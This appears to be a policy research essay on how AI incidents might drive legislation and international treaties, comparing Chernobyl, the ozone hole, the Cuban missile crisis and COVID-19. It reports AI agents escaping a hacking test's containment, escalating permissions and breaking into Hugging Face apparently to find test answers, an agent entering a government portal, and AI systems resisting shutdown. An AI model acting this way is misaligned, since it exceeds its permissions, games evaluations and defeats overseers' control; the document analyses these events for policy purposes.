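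Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 per person won the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes, although each dollar was worth about $15 in prevented damage. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

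Healy and Malhotra found little support for the idea that voters ignore preparedness projects because they are short-sighted. Voters ignored even projects that the government began and finished within one presidential term. Who received the money did matter, since voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief for public purposes, such as clearing debris.

More recent research suggests that Americans do value prevention. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes a survey of 3,000 people by Nicholas Short, Martin Gilens and Tali Mendelberg in which 69 per cent preferred prevention and 20 per cent preferred relief. A majority wanted more spent on prevention even if it meant sacrifices such as higher taxes. The two findings are compatible, since people can sincerely prefer prevention and still not notice which politician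 funded a flood barrier.

AI regulation doesn't send voters cheques, so the vote prices are weak evidence about it, but the problem of visibility still applies. An official who takes a dangerous model offline after a break-in will be on the news, while one who funded the tests that prevented a break-in has no event to point to. Work by Short and his colleagues suggests that voters might reward the second official, but the official would have to tell them about the tests.

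### The responses that compete

#### More AI for defence

In its July announcement, OpenAI concluded from its own failure that advanced models need to help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine speed. It admitted Hugging Face, the victim, to the programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", though his company makes its money by hosting models.

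The argument is good because an attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to find them all, and that tedious work suits an AI agent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called the break-in the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms software security. Hugging Face had needed a model to read its logs quickly.

But the same abilities help attackers, and a policy of arming defenders has no natural stopping point, because each new attack becomes a reason to build a stronger model. The policy also doesn't address the cause of this incident. Better security would have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents might have looked for the test answers somewhere else.

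#### A race with a rival

Trump made the case for racing in September, when he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". If the United States slows down and China doesn't, Americans could face the same dangers from models they have no power to regulate, which is a serious objection to slowing down alone. The risk of racing is that each country cuts its testing to stay ahead, then treats the other's haste as proof that it was right.

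Sputnik is an imperfect comparison because it was a rival's success, whereas the Hugging Face break-in was an American company's failure. A Chinese model that clearly beat the American ones would be much closer to Sputnik, and would probably speed up development more than any number of break-ins by American AI agents.

The American public seems less keen on the AI race than its president is. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' focus groups worried that nothing would make China restrain itself, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. A few focus groups can't represent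 the country, but fear of China evidently doesn't have to lead to support for racing.

The forum post *Warning shots* is more hopeful about leaders, arguing that they can come to favour restraint without a catastrophe because advanced AI could kill them along with everyone else. It mainly compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before the first explosion. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament. They then built enormous arsenals, so leaders' fear for their own lives doesn't rule out a race.

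#### Secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some details private for a while. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. Publishing the flaw before the vendor could fix it would have helped criminals. Security researchers routinely wait for a fix before they publish a flaw.

That reason justifies withholding technical details for a few weeks, but not a company's general account of what went wrong. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the 23-page report from Hugging Face, the victim, with OpenAI's brief update in late July. The companies most likely to see a warning sign first also have the most to lose from publishing it. Governments are also tempted to keep risks secret. Clear proof that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory might have led to a ban on the riskiest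 virus research, but it might also have led countries to expand that research and hide it better.

#### Federal override of state laws

A single national law has advantages, because a model is the same in Texas as in California and a federal regulator can hire specialists that most states can't afford.

An override does the most damage if Congress removes state protections and puts little in their place. A weak federal law could have cancelled the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois in the name of responding to the crisis. One policy that Engagious' participants supported would let states pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing, which is a sensible condition.

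#### Hasty rules

The argument for legislating quickly is that policy windows close, and legislators can amend a flawed law later. If they wait for a full investigation, they may have an excellent bill but too few votes to pass it.

A hasty rule can easily miss the cause, though. Suppose Congress had responded to the July incidents by banning internet access during hacking tests. The ban would have covered Anthropic's accidental connections, but it would not have prevented the break-in by OpenAI's models, whose test already had no direct internet access. Those models got out through the package store, gave themselves further permissions and moved across the research network until they reached a machine that was online.

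A better rule would have required developers to show that a capable model couldn't escape containment, and to monitor for attempts to escape. Such a rule is harder to draft in the week after an incident, which is a reason to draft it beforehand.

### What prepared proposals can change

Advocates who respond early can influence how people understand an incident. Research on news coverage suggests that the leading media largely settle within two or three days whether people see an event as one faulty product or as a sign of a wider problem. The first explanation tends to stick. Advocates can therefore decide in advance who will explain an incident to the press, who will brief legislators, which measure they will propose, and which bad ideas they expect to argue against.

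People can take a near miss as proof that the system works. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* points out that a narrow escape can lead people either to take the danger seriously or to decide that it was exaggerated because nothing terrible happened. Some people treat the near misses of the Cold War as evidence that nuclear war was never likely. Advocates need to be ready to answer this argument, for instance by explaining exactly which safeguard failed and what harm was avoided only by luck.

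Proposals should also be specific. The conservatives in Engagious' groups distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but were open to particular measures. Gun-control campaigners have learned to prepare specific proposals. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that better organisation would leave them "ready to promote specific policies" whenever the issue returned to the news.

Poliquin's own study shows the limits of preparing a bill in advance. It doesn't change who controls the legislature, and gun-rights groups can do it too. AI campaigners would benefit from having more than one proposal ready, perhaps a full licensing law for a sympathetic Congress and a narrow reporting duty for a reluctant one. If Congress won't act at all, they could turn to an agency that can act under an existing law.

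An old draft can also fail to cover the new problem, as the AI Kill Switch Act may have done by exempting tests. To catch this kind of mistake, sponsors should check before the vote whether the bill would have applied to the latest incident.

The main objection to this preparation is that campaigners with a bill ready will be tempted to promote it after every incident. If they describe an incident like a false tip to the Philadelphia police as a near-extinction event, officials will reasonably stop listening, and they may not start again when a model does something far worse. Constant alarm can also make the public less concerned. People adjust their idea of what is normal every few years, so a series of slightly worse incidents can worry them less than one clear break with the past.

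Small incidents are still worth raising, because a run of them can open a policy window and each one is useful for building dull but necessary things such as reporting channels. Proposed measures should fit the event. The false tip, for example, is a fair argument for stricter limits on what agents may submit to real websites, but a poor one for halting AI development.

Campaigners could make this discipline credible by committing to it before anything happens. A contributor to the forum discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests asking politicians and military leaders to agree in advance which demonstrations or events would require action. One example might be a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. Campaigners would then have to admit when an incident fell short, and officials would find it harder to dismiss one that met the agreed criteria.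 But informal promises are easy to break, and a politician who had agreed to act might still decide that the event wasn't a real warning shot and wait for the next one.

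## When accidents and discoveries have produced treaties

A legislature can turn a prepared proposal into national law, but it cannot bind other countries. Binding them takes a treaty, and governments are usually reluctant to sign one that limits their own industries or armed forces. A few such treaties have quickly followed an accident, a scientific discovery or a narrow escape from war. Other events that caused as much alarm led to no treaty, or to one that has yet to take effect.

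### How long the treaties took

The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI, compared several of these events to judge whether an AI incident might lead to an international agreement. The table lists the main cases, with times counted from the month of the event.

| Event | Response | Time to adoption | Time to entry into force | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | US–Soviet hotline, June 1963 | 8 months | 8 months | Ordinary diplomatic channels |
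| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 10 months | 12 months | Test-ban talks since 1958 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | US reforms, no treaty | – | – | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with voluntary safety standards |
| Ozone hole reported, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months | 44 months | Framework treaty and a 1987 target for a protocol |
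| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on early notification, September 1986 | 5 months | 6 months | IAEA guidelines of 1985 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on assistance, September 1986 | 5 months | 10 months | IAEA guidelines of 1984 |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Non-binding action plan, September 2011 | 6 months | Never binding | IAEA and both Chernobyl conventions |
| COVID-19 declared a global emergency, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | 64 months | Not in force after 83 months | World Health Organization (WHO) and binding health regulations |

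Some of the differences come from the rules on entry into force. Under the draft in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the notification convention would take effect 30 days after three states had consented, and a state could consent just by signing. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 states that together made up two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it covered. The Pandemic Agreement will need 60 ratifications. A duty to warn is useful even if only two neighbours accept it, whereas a limit on production achieves little if manufacturers can move to a country that hasn't joined. Negotiators of a restrictive treaty therefore have good reason to accept a slower start.

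How long a treaty took also depends on the starting date. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol took 13 years if counted from that warning.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault, made worse by operators' mistakes, led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reformed operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its plants and compare their performance. France and the Netherlands sent observers. No government pushed for a treaty at the time. *The Option Space* attributes this to the lack of harm abroad. The accident had exposed failings that the United States could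 fix by itself.

From 1981 to 1984, the United States tried and failed to persuade other countries to negotiate a convention on emergency response to nuclear accidents, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Many countries thought a convention would intrude on national matters such as safety regulation. They settled for voluntary guidelines from the UN-affiliated International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which published one set on mutual assistance in 1984 and another on early warning in 1985.

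On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet Union gave the IAEA no official notice for two days. By then radiation had spread over much of Europe, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected it. Guidelines on early warning had existed for a year, but the Soviet government had not followed them. Countries that had been content with guidelines now wanted a binding duty to give warning.

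The IAEA's board called for two draft treaties on 21 May. Experts from 62 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Vienna on 21 July and had agreed on both texts by 15 August. The IAEA's members adopted them on 26 September, and 50 countries signed at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

The experts could work this fast because the IAEA had already done much of the drafting. The board told them to build on the two sets of guidelines, which rested on older work. Collins, Emmerson and Ha-Vinh, who all worked for the agency, trace that work in *Intercambio de información y ayuda mutua en casos de emergencia* to a Nordic agreement of 1963 and to model agreements that the IAEA sent its members in 1967. They complain that such guidance tends to sit unused because governments assume they will never need it.

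The Soviet Union was also already a member of the IAEA. The Option Space doubts that Moscow would have attended a conference called by Western governments, or that those governments would have trusted one called by Moscow. The Soviet Union could veto action in the UN Security Council and did not belong to the OECD, so neither was a good alternative. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, was in the Soviet Union with a team within two weeks of the accident. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the team's hosts gave them no systematic data on radiation levels, but that Blix said he was "emphatically" satisfied with the hosts' candour. In August the Soviet Union gave a full account of the accident at an IAEA conference.

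Chernobyl almost certainly caused the two conventions adopted in 1986. Much of the same proposal had failed in 1984 at the same agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency, with most of the same governments involved, which makes the two attempts as close to an experiment as any of these cases. Soviet politics had also changed by 1986, as Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to promote openness, but that wouldn't explain why so many other governments dropped their objections.

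### The ozone hole

The ozone layer filters out ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. On 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which provided for research, monitoring and cooperation but set no limits on chemicals, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* explains. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit chemicals that deplete ozone.

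Governments had set the timetable for a binding protocol before anyone published the discovery of the ozone hole, which is usually credited with frightening the world into acting. At the end of the Vienna conference, the United States and its allies introduced a separate resolution that told the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to reopen negotiations, with 1987 as the target date. Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on a book by the American negotiator Richard Benedick, recounts that European industry opposed the resolution and many governments had little enthusiasm for it. It passed with help from Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands, and under pressure from UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* credits this mandate with making immediate action possible after the discovery.

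The ozone hole was also weaker evidence at the time than people now assume. Benedick (2005) told a US Senate committee that during the negotiations most scientists saw it as an anomaly that didn't fit their models of ozone loss and might have had a natural cause. The public wasn't demanding action very loudly either. Dialogue Earth cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water.

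The discovery of the ozone hole probably still helped negotiators meet a deadline they already had. Negotiators often miss their targets, and these had been badly deadlocked before the hole was widely reported. Chernobyl played a larger role, because without it nobody would have been drafting a nuclear convention in 1986.

The other half of the usual explanation is that substitutes for CFCs made a treaty possible. The chemical industry lobbied against regulation for about ten years after the 1974 warning. The Option Space argues that DuPont, a leading manufacturer, then developed profitable alternatives and came to support a treaty, which removed the strongest political obstacle. Dialogue Earth disputes this part as well. If it is right, the treaty helped create a market for substitutes at least as much as substitutes helped make the treaty possible. This matters when deciding whether to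 postpone a treaty until a technical solution is ready.

The protocol's design made it easier to sign while the science was unsettled. An American negotiator interviewed by ADST, an oral history project for diplomats, said it first covered five CFCs and three halons, which are used to put out fires. The original text, in UNEP's *Article 2*, first held each country's consumption of CFCs to its 1986 level. A cut to 80 per cent of that level was due in July 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018). A further cut, to half the 1986 level, would follow in 1998 unless members voted by a two-thirds majority to change it. These limits were binding, but members could adjust them together as the evidence changed, and a government that doubted the science in 1987 had several years before the deeper cuts took effect.

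### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and came close to war with the Soviet Union. The two governments had struggled to exchange messages quickly during the crisis, and the following June they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

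The Cuban missile crisis explains the hotline better than it explains the test ban. The hotline addressed the slow communication that both leaders had just experienced. Talks on a test ban had begun four years before the crisis, and people had worried about radioactive fallout even longer. The crisis may have made both governments more willing to compromise, but they already had a reason to want a ban and a fair idea of its terms.

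No international organisation had to draft either agreement or bring the parties together. With only two or three governments involved, leaders who want a deal can negotiate it directly. A hotline also costs almost nothing and limits no one's weapons, so it is an attractive first step between rivals. The United States announced a similar first step, a channel for AI incidents, after its September 2026 summit with China.

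The Option Space argues that the 1963 agreements laid the groundwork for later ones, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first US–Soviet limits on strategic weapons in 1972. That is plausible, since the same governments had learned that they could reach a deal and keep it, but the sequence alone doesn't prove that the 1963 agreements led to the later ones.

### COVID-19 and Fukushima

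COVID-19 reached almost every country and killed millions of people, and the WHO already existed to coordinate a response. Even so, its members didn't agree to negotiate a treaty until December 2021 or adopt one until 20 May 2025, and it still isn't open for signature.

The obstacle is an annex on a proposed system in which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Agreement is hard because a country gives up its leverage when it shares a sample, before any vaccine exists. Poorer countries had good reason to want firm promises, because wealthy ones had bought a disproportionate share of the COVID-19 vaccines.

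Negotiators couldn't settle the details of pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) in time, so they adopted the Pandemic Agreement and left the PABS annex for later. Under the resolution printed in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), a working group was to finish the annex for the World Health Assembly of May 2026. An addition to Article 33 keeps the agreement closed for signature until the assembly has adopted the annex, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*. The working group missed its deadline, and the assembly gave it another year, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. In September, one of the agreement's architects warned against further delay in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). By November, governments were promising to finish in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member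 States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Changing an existing instrument was easier than creating a new one. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments strengthened the International Health Regulations within two years, and they revised them again in 2024, a year before they adopted the Pandemic Agreement. The EU's ban on undressing apps also passed quickly because it changed an existing law.

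Fukushima is the case hardest to reconcile with the view that severity drives treaties. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Japanese plant, and the accident received the maximum rating of seven on the international scale for nuclear accidents, the same as Chernobyl. France was pressing for deep reforms of the international safety rules, and its president planned to raise them at a summit of leading economies, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl, and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms*. But the IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan.

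One likely reason is that the easy treaty already existed. After Chernobyl, governments had filled an obvious gap by requiring states to warn their neighbours. After Fukushima, the main issue left was how to make reactors safer, which many governments considered a national matter. John Ahearne, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cautioned that it had taken several years after both earlier accidents to work out what could have prevented them. Unlike a duty to warn, a sensible design rule requires knowing why the reactor failed.

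### Five proposed conditions

The Option Space concludes that a shock is more likely to lead to an international agreement if five conditions are already in place:

- **Existing institutions:** a body with technical expertise and enough trust to bring governments together and draft a treaty.
- **Clear attribution:** unambiguous evidence of what caused the event.
- **Harm across borders:** direct damage to several countries.
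- **Political alignment:** incentives strong enough to overcome rivalry and other barriers to cooperation.
- **Available solutions:** technical or policy responses that governments can adopt quickly.

The grades below are judgements, and several could reasonably be different.

| Case | Institutions | Attribution | Harm across borders | Political alignment | Solutions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
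| Cuban missile crisis | No | Yes | Threatened | Yes | Yes | Hotline, partial test ban |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No treaty |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Disputed | Expected | Yes, by 1987 | Partly | Limits on production |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | On warning and aid only | Yes | Two conventions |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | Non-binding plan |
| COVID-19 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Treaty not yet open for signature |

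International institutions seem to matter most when dozens of countries have to agree on a technical text quickly. They don't guarantee a treaty, since the IAEA existed during Three Mile Island and Fukushima and neither accident produced one. The Cuban missile crisis showed that countries can sometimes reach agreement without them.

Clear attribution has a similarly mixed record. Everyone knew which plant had failed at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and no treaty followed. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole, although there was already a well-developed theory of how CFCs destroy ozone. The dispute over whether COVID-19 came from animals or a laboratory damaged relations between the United States and China. But it is a less likely reason that the pandemic agreement's annex is unfinished, since governments would disagree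 about who gets the vaccines regardless of where the virus came from.

Only Chernobyl and COVID-19 caused actual harm across borders, and they led to the fastest and slowest agreements in the table. The prospect of harm was enough to produce the 1963 and 1987 agreements. Whether a solution was ready is hard to grade because nearly every problem has some proposed solution, and what matters is whether governments will accept it. For example, binding reactor standards were as available in 1986 as the duty to warn that governments accepted.

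Political alignment fits the results best, but partly because it is easy to infer that governments were aligned from the fact that they signed. The condition is useful only if someone can assess it beforehand. Before Chernobyl, the refusals of 1981 to 1984 would have been a fair guide to a nuclear convention's chances. Negotiators' instructions are another good indicator. The American expert in Vienna told the meeting that until the day before, he had been under orders to oppose any mention of nuclear weapons activities in the notification convention.

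Six cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and most of those combinations never appear. The conditions also overlap. Soviet membership of the IAEA counts as both an institution and political alignment, and DuPont's substitutes, if they mattered, count as both a solution and a change in politics.

The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. The Option Space picked well-documented events that people in AI governance often mention, and it calls its conclusions a rough map. Accidents that produced no treaty tend to be forgotten, so a list of famous cases probably overstates how often accidents lead to treaties. The list also leaves out treaties that needed no disaster, such as those on Antarctica and outer space. A better test would have people who don't know the outcomes grade the conditions for a long list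 of disasters. The Option Space suggests adding acid rain, the 1973 oil shock and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. Estonia would be especially useful because cyberattacks, like AI incidents, are difficult to attribute.

### Fast agreements and strong agreements

States agreed on the Chernobyl conventions quickly, partly because the conventions required little of them. Under the first, a state that has an accident must notify the IAEA and any country that the radiation might reach, and tell them what it knows about the time, place, cause and likely spread. Under the second, a state asked for help must promptly say whether it can provide any, but it may refuse. Neither convention limits which reactors a country may build or how it runs them.

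Austria, Finland and West Germany went much further and proposed mandatory safety standards with international inspections. The United States and many other members replied that these would infringe national sovereignty, cost too much and lower standards to what every country would accept. GAO reports that in a 1983 survey of 62 countries that had or planned nuclear power, only nine said they had officially endorsed the existing voluntary standards or used them as a legal requirement. Binding rules would have required real changes in most of the others. Governments didn't adopt a treaty on reactor safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until 1994, eight years after Chernobyl.

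Even the duty to warn had gaps. Iran and others wanted it to cover accidents with nuclear weapons, and Iran threatened to block the text before giving way. Under the final version, states may report such accidents but don't have to, though all five recognised nuclear powers promised to do so. States must report a release only if it could cross a border and be of "radiological safety significance" to another country. France and Italy objected that the state with the accident would decide what was significant. The United States answered that a numerical threshold would require instant calculations when the data were worst, which might delay a warning.

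Both sides had a point, but the Soviet explanation for the delay in reporting Chernobyl supports the French and Italian worry. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said officials had not grasped the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. If that was true, the same officials could have obeyed the new convention and still said nothing for two days. When reporters asked Blix what difference the convention would have made, he answered only that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

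The Montreal Protocol took 28 months to adopt, more than five times as long, and required far more of its members. They had to limit production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals from a fixed date and restrict trade in them with countries that stayed out. That is quick for a treaty that restricts a major industry, but slow compared with the pace of AI development.

A slow negotiation doesn't guarantee a strong treaty. The Pandemic Agreement has taken longer than any other case in the table, and it gives the WHO no direct enforcement power. The test ban took only ten months and prohibited some nuclear tests, but the nuclear powers could keep testing underground, so they gave up less than it seems. How long a treaty takes appears to depend mostly on what governments would have to give up and how sharply they disagree about who should bear the burden. A frightening event can make them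 more willing to accept that burden, but it doesn't reduce it.

A modest agreement can grow, especially if its drafters plan for it. The inspection institute that American nuclear companies founded after Three Mile Island became the model for a worldwide association after Chernobyl. The Montreal Protocol's members kept tightening its limits and extending them to more chemicals, and they have phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

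## What evidence moves states toward a binding AI agreement

A government that signs a binding limit on its own AI industry gives something up immediately and gets only other countries' promises in return. Before signing, it has to believe four things: that the danger is real, that it would suffer along with everyone else, that it can check whether other countries are complying, and that the agreement is better than acting alone. An alarming incident mostly supports the first belief. The other three need different evidence, and governments had much less of it in 2026.

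### Four beliefs

Incidents and laboratory demonstrations both help show that the danger is real, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. Nobody can dismiss a break-in at a real company as an artificial test, but it happens once and the developer holds most of the records. A laboratory can repeat a demonstration and let a foreign government's scientists run it themselves. Scientists advising the United Nations reported in July that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw. A sceptical government can test that finding on its own models. The most convincing evidence would be a behaviour that causes an incident in one country and then appears in tests in several others.

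A minister can accept all this and still think the harm will fall on someone else. Chernobyl's fallout showed much of Europe within days that an accident in one country could harm others. AI incidents have crossed borders too, as when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal, but an American company's failure doesn't show whether Chinese models would fail in the same way. If a Chinese laboratory found the same behaviour in a Chinese model, that would probably persuade the Chinese government more than any number of American reports.

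Evidence on whether a country can check on its rivals comes from intelligence agencies and verification trials. During negotiations for the partial test ban of 1963, instruments couldn't reliably tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year. Moscow offered two or three. Their failure to agree is a main reason the treaty didn't ban underground tests. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made a deal with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The trial produced useful data about earthquakes and explosions and showed that Moscow would let foreign monitors in.

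The fourth belief depends on the alternatives to a deal. A government needs to know how far ahead or behind it is, what it would lose by slowing down, and what its rival will do if the talks fail. Intelligence helps answer these questions, but it can encourage either a deal or a race. For example, a report that the rival is close behind makes a joint limit look attractive, but it also makes a sprint look urgent.

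The effect of each belief depends on the others. A government that is terrified of advanced AI but sure that everyone else will cheat has a reason to build it first.

### The threshold experiments

Fear of a shared catastrophe can make people cooperate, but this depends heavily on what they know about the catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) with 400 students in Germany, who played a game for real money in groups of ten.

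Each player had €20 in a fund and €11 in chips, ten worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each. Players could keep their chips or contribute them, and each contributed chip paid 5 cents to each of the ten group members. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, a catastrophe cost every member €15. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

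Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of the game, with ten groups in each. In the first, players knew the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the second, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips. In the fourth, both were uncertain.

| What players knew about the threshold | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 20 | 18 avoided catastrophe |
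| Somewhere from 100 to 200 chips | 20 | 16 made catastrophe certain; the other four faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Uncertainty about where the loss began destroyed cooperation, and the arithmetic explains why.

With a known threshold of 150, each player's fair share is 15 chips, made up of all ten cheap ones and five expensive ones, which together cost €6. If the other nine players have given their share, the tenth can save at most €6 by holding back, but will lose €15 because the group misses the threshold. A player who trusts the others to contribute therefore has no reason to hold back. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The group can still fail, because giving nothing is also stable: one player has only 20 chips and can't reach the threshold alone.

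When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip contributed in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, on top of the usual 5 cents. An expensive chip costs its owner €1 to contribute and returns 20 cents, so the owner does better to keep it. But the same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone would gain if everyone gave, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

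The same calculation shows how much more precisely scientists would have to locate the threshold. If it lies in a range *w* chips wide, an expensive chip returns 0.05 + 15/*w* euros to the player who gives it. That exceeds €1 only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found that behaviour changed sharply at a dividing line of this kind. Research that narrows the range from 100 chips to 50 may therefore have no effect on behaviour unless further research narrows it past that line.

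Governments know far less about AI than these students knew about their game. They haven't agreed on what to measure, let alone on the threshold where the danger starts. The measure could be a model's hacking ability, the computing power behind it, or the share of AI research that AI does by itself. If the experiments apply to governments, an incident that makes a possible catastrophe look worse will do little for a treaty, but evidence of how close the threshold is could help a great deal. Unlike the students, some governments doubt that a threshold exists, so an incident can still help by persuading them that it does.

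It is hard to say how far these results apply to AI. Agreement on AI should be easier in one respect, because two countries build most of the leading models, and two governments that deal with each other every year can bargain and retaliate in ways that ten strangers playing once cannot. But a single developer could cross a dangerous AI threshold alone, whereas the outcome in the game, as with the climate, depended on everyone's total. The temptation is also larger, since a student who contributed less kept a few euros, while a country that continues development may gain a military lead, and each new model will probably turn out fine.

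If there is no natural threshold to rely on, negotiators can set one. In September, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders of Finland and Norway asked UN members to consider an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A negotiated threshold gives inspectors something to measure, but it doesn't turn the dilemma back into a coordination game, because everyone knows that slightly exceeding it won't by itself cause a disaster. Students who faced an uncertain threshold also proposed sensible targets, then gave much less than they had pledged. A negotiated threshold therefore needs a penalty for exceeding it. Trade restrictions served that purpose in the Montreal Protocol on ozone, and restrictions on the supply of advanced chips might do the same for AI.

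### Expert communities

Someone has to tell governments where the danger starts, and ministers seldom trust a rival's experts. Peter Haas, an American political scientist, studied how specialists get around this. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) he described networks of recognised experts, spread across several countries, who have four things in common:

- values that give them a reason to act
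- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
- a policy goal

Haas's best-known case is the Mediterranean, where countries with poor relations agreed in the 1970s on a plan to clean up the sea they shared. In *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989), he traced the plan's success to ecologists and marine scientists who worked with the UN Environment Programme and then gained influence inside their own governments. Algeria and Egypt were reluctant at first but came to support the plan as their specialists gained influence. These specialists persuaded ministers largely because they were on the ministers' own staff.

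Governments choose which experts to promote, so experts may gain influence after a policy change that had other causes. Haas responded to this objection by comparing countries and looking at the timing, which helps but can't settle the matter. It is safe enough to make a modest version of his claim, that a shared diagnosis makes agreement easier for governments that have some interest in agreeing.

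The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, is a candidate for such a community. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. In its first report, published in the week before governments met in Geneva in July, the panel said that policymakers need robust evidence to regulate AI but that the evidence can't keep up with the technology, according to GDN Online, a Bahraini newspaper.

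The panel's second publication gives diplomats from countries such as Kenya or China a joint assessment of an incident that they can cite without relying on OpenAI or the US government. The publication, released on 21 September, is a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises it. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system. The brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with stronger agents, and it doesn't predict a severe loss of control.

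Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treats careless management as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary corporate liability. This is a little unfair, since the panel writes in its summary that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity. If the cause was negligence, each country can deal with it in its own courts, but no country can protect itself by suing its own companies if current training methods lead agents to adopt goals of their own, as the panel fears. A government that doesn't want to sign a binding agreement can therefore cite the experts who blame negligence.

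The panel also lacks Haas's fourth ingredient, by design. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Preliminary Report*, 2026). That limit probably helped it attract members from every region, but it also means somebody else has to draft and promote a treaty.

### What governments agreed in 2026

None of the year's main diplomatic steps on frontier AI created a legal obligation. These steps differ in what governments promised and in whether officials cited the summer's incidents as their reason.

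| Development | What governments agreed | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
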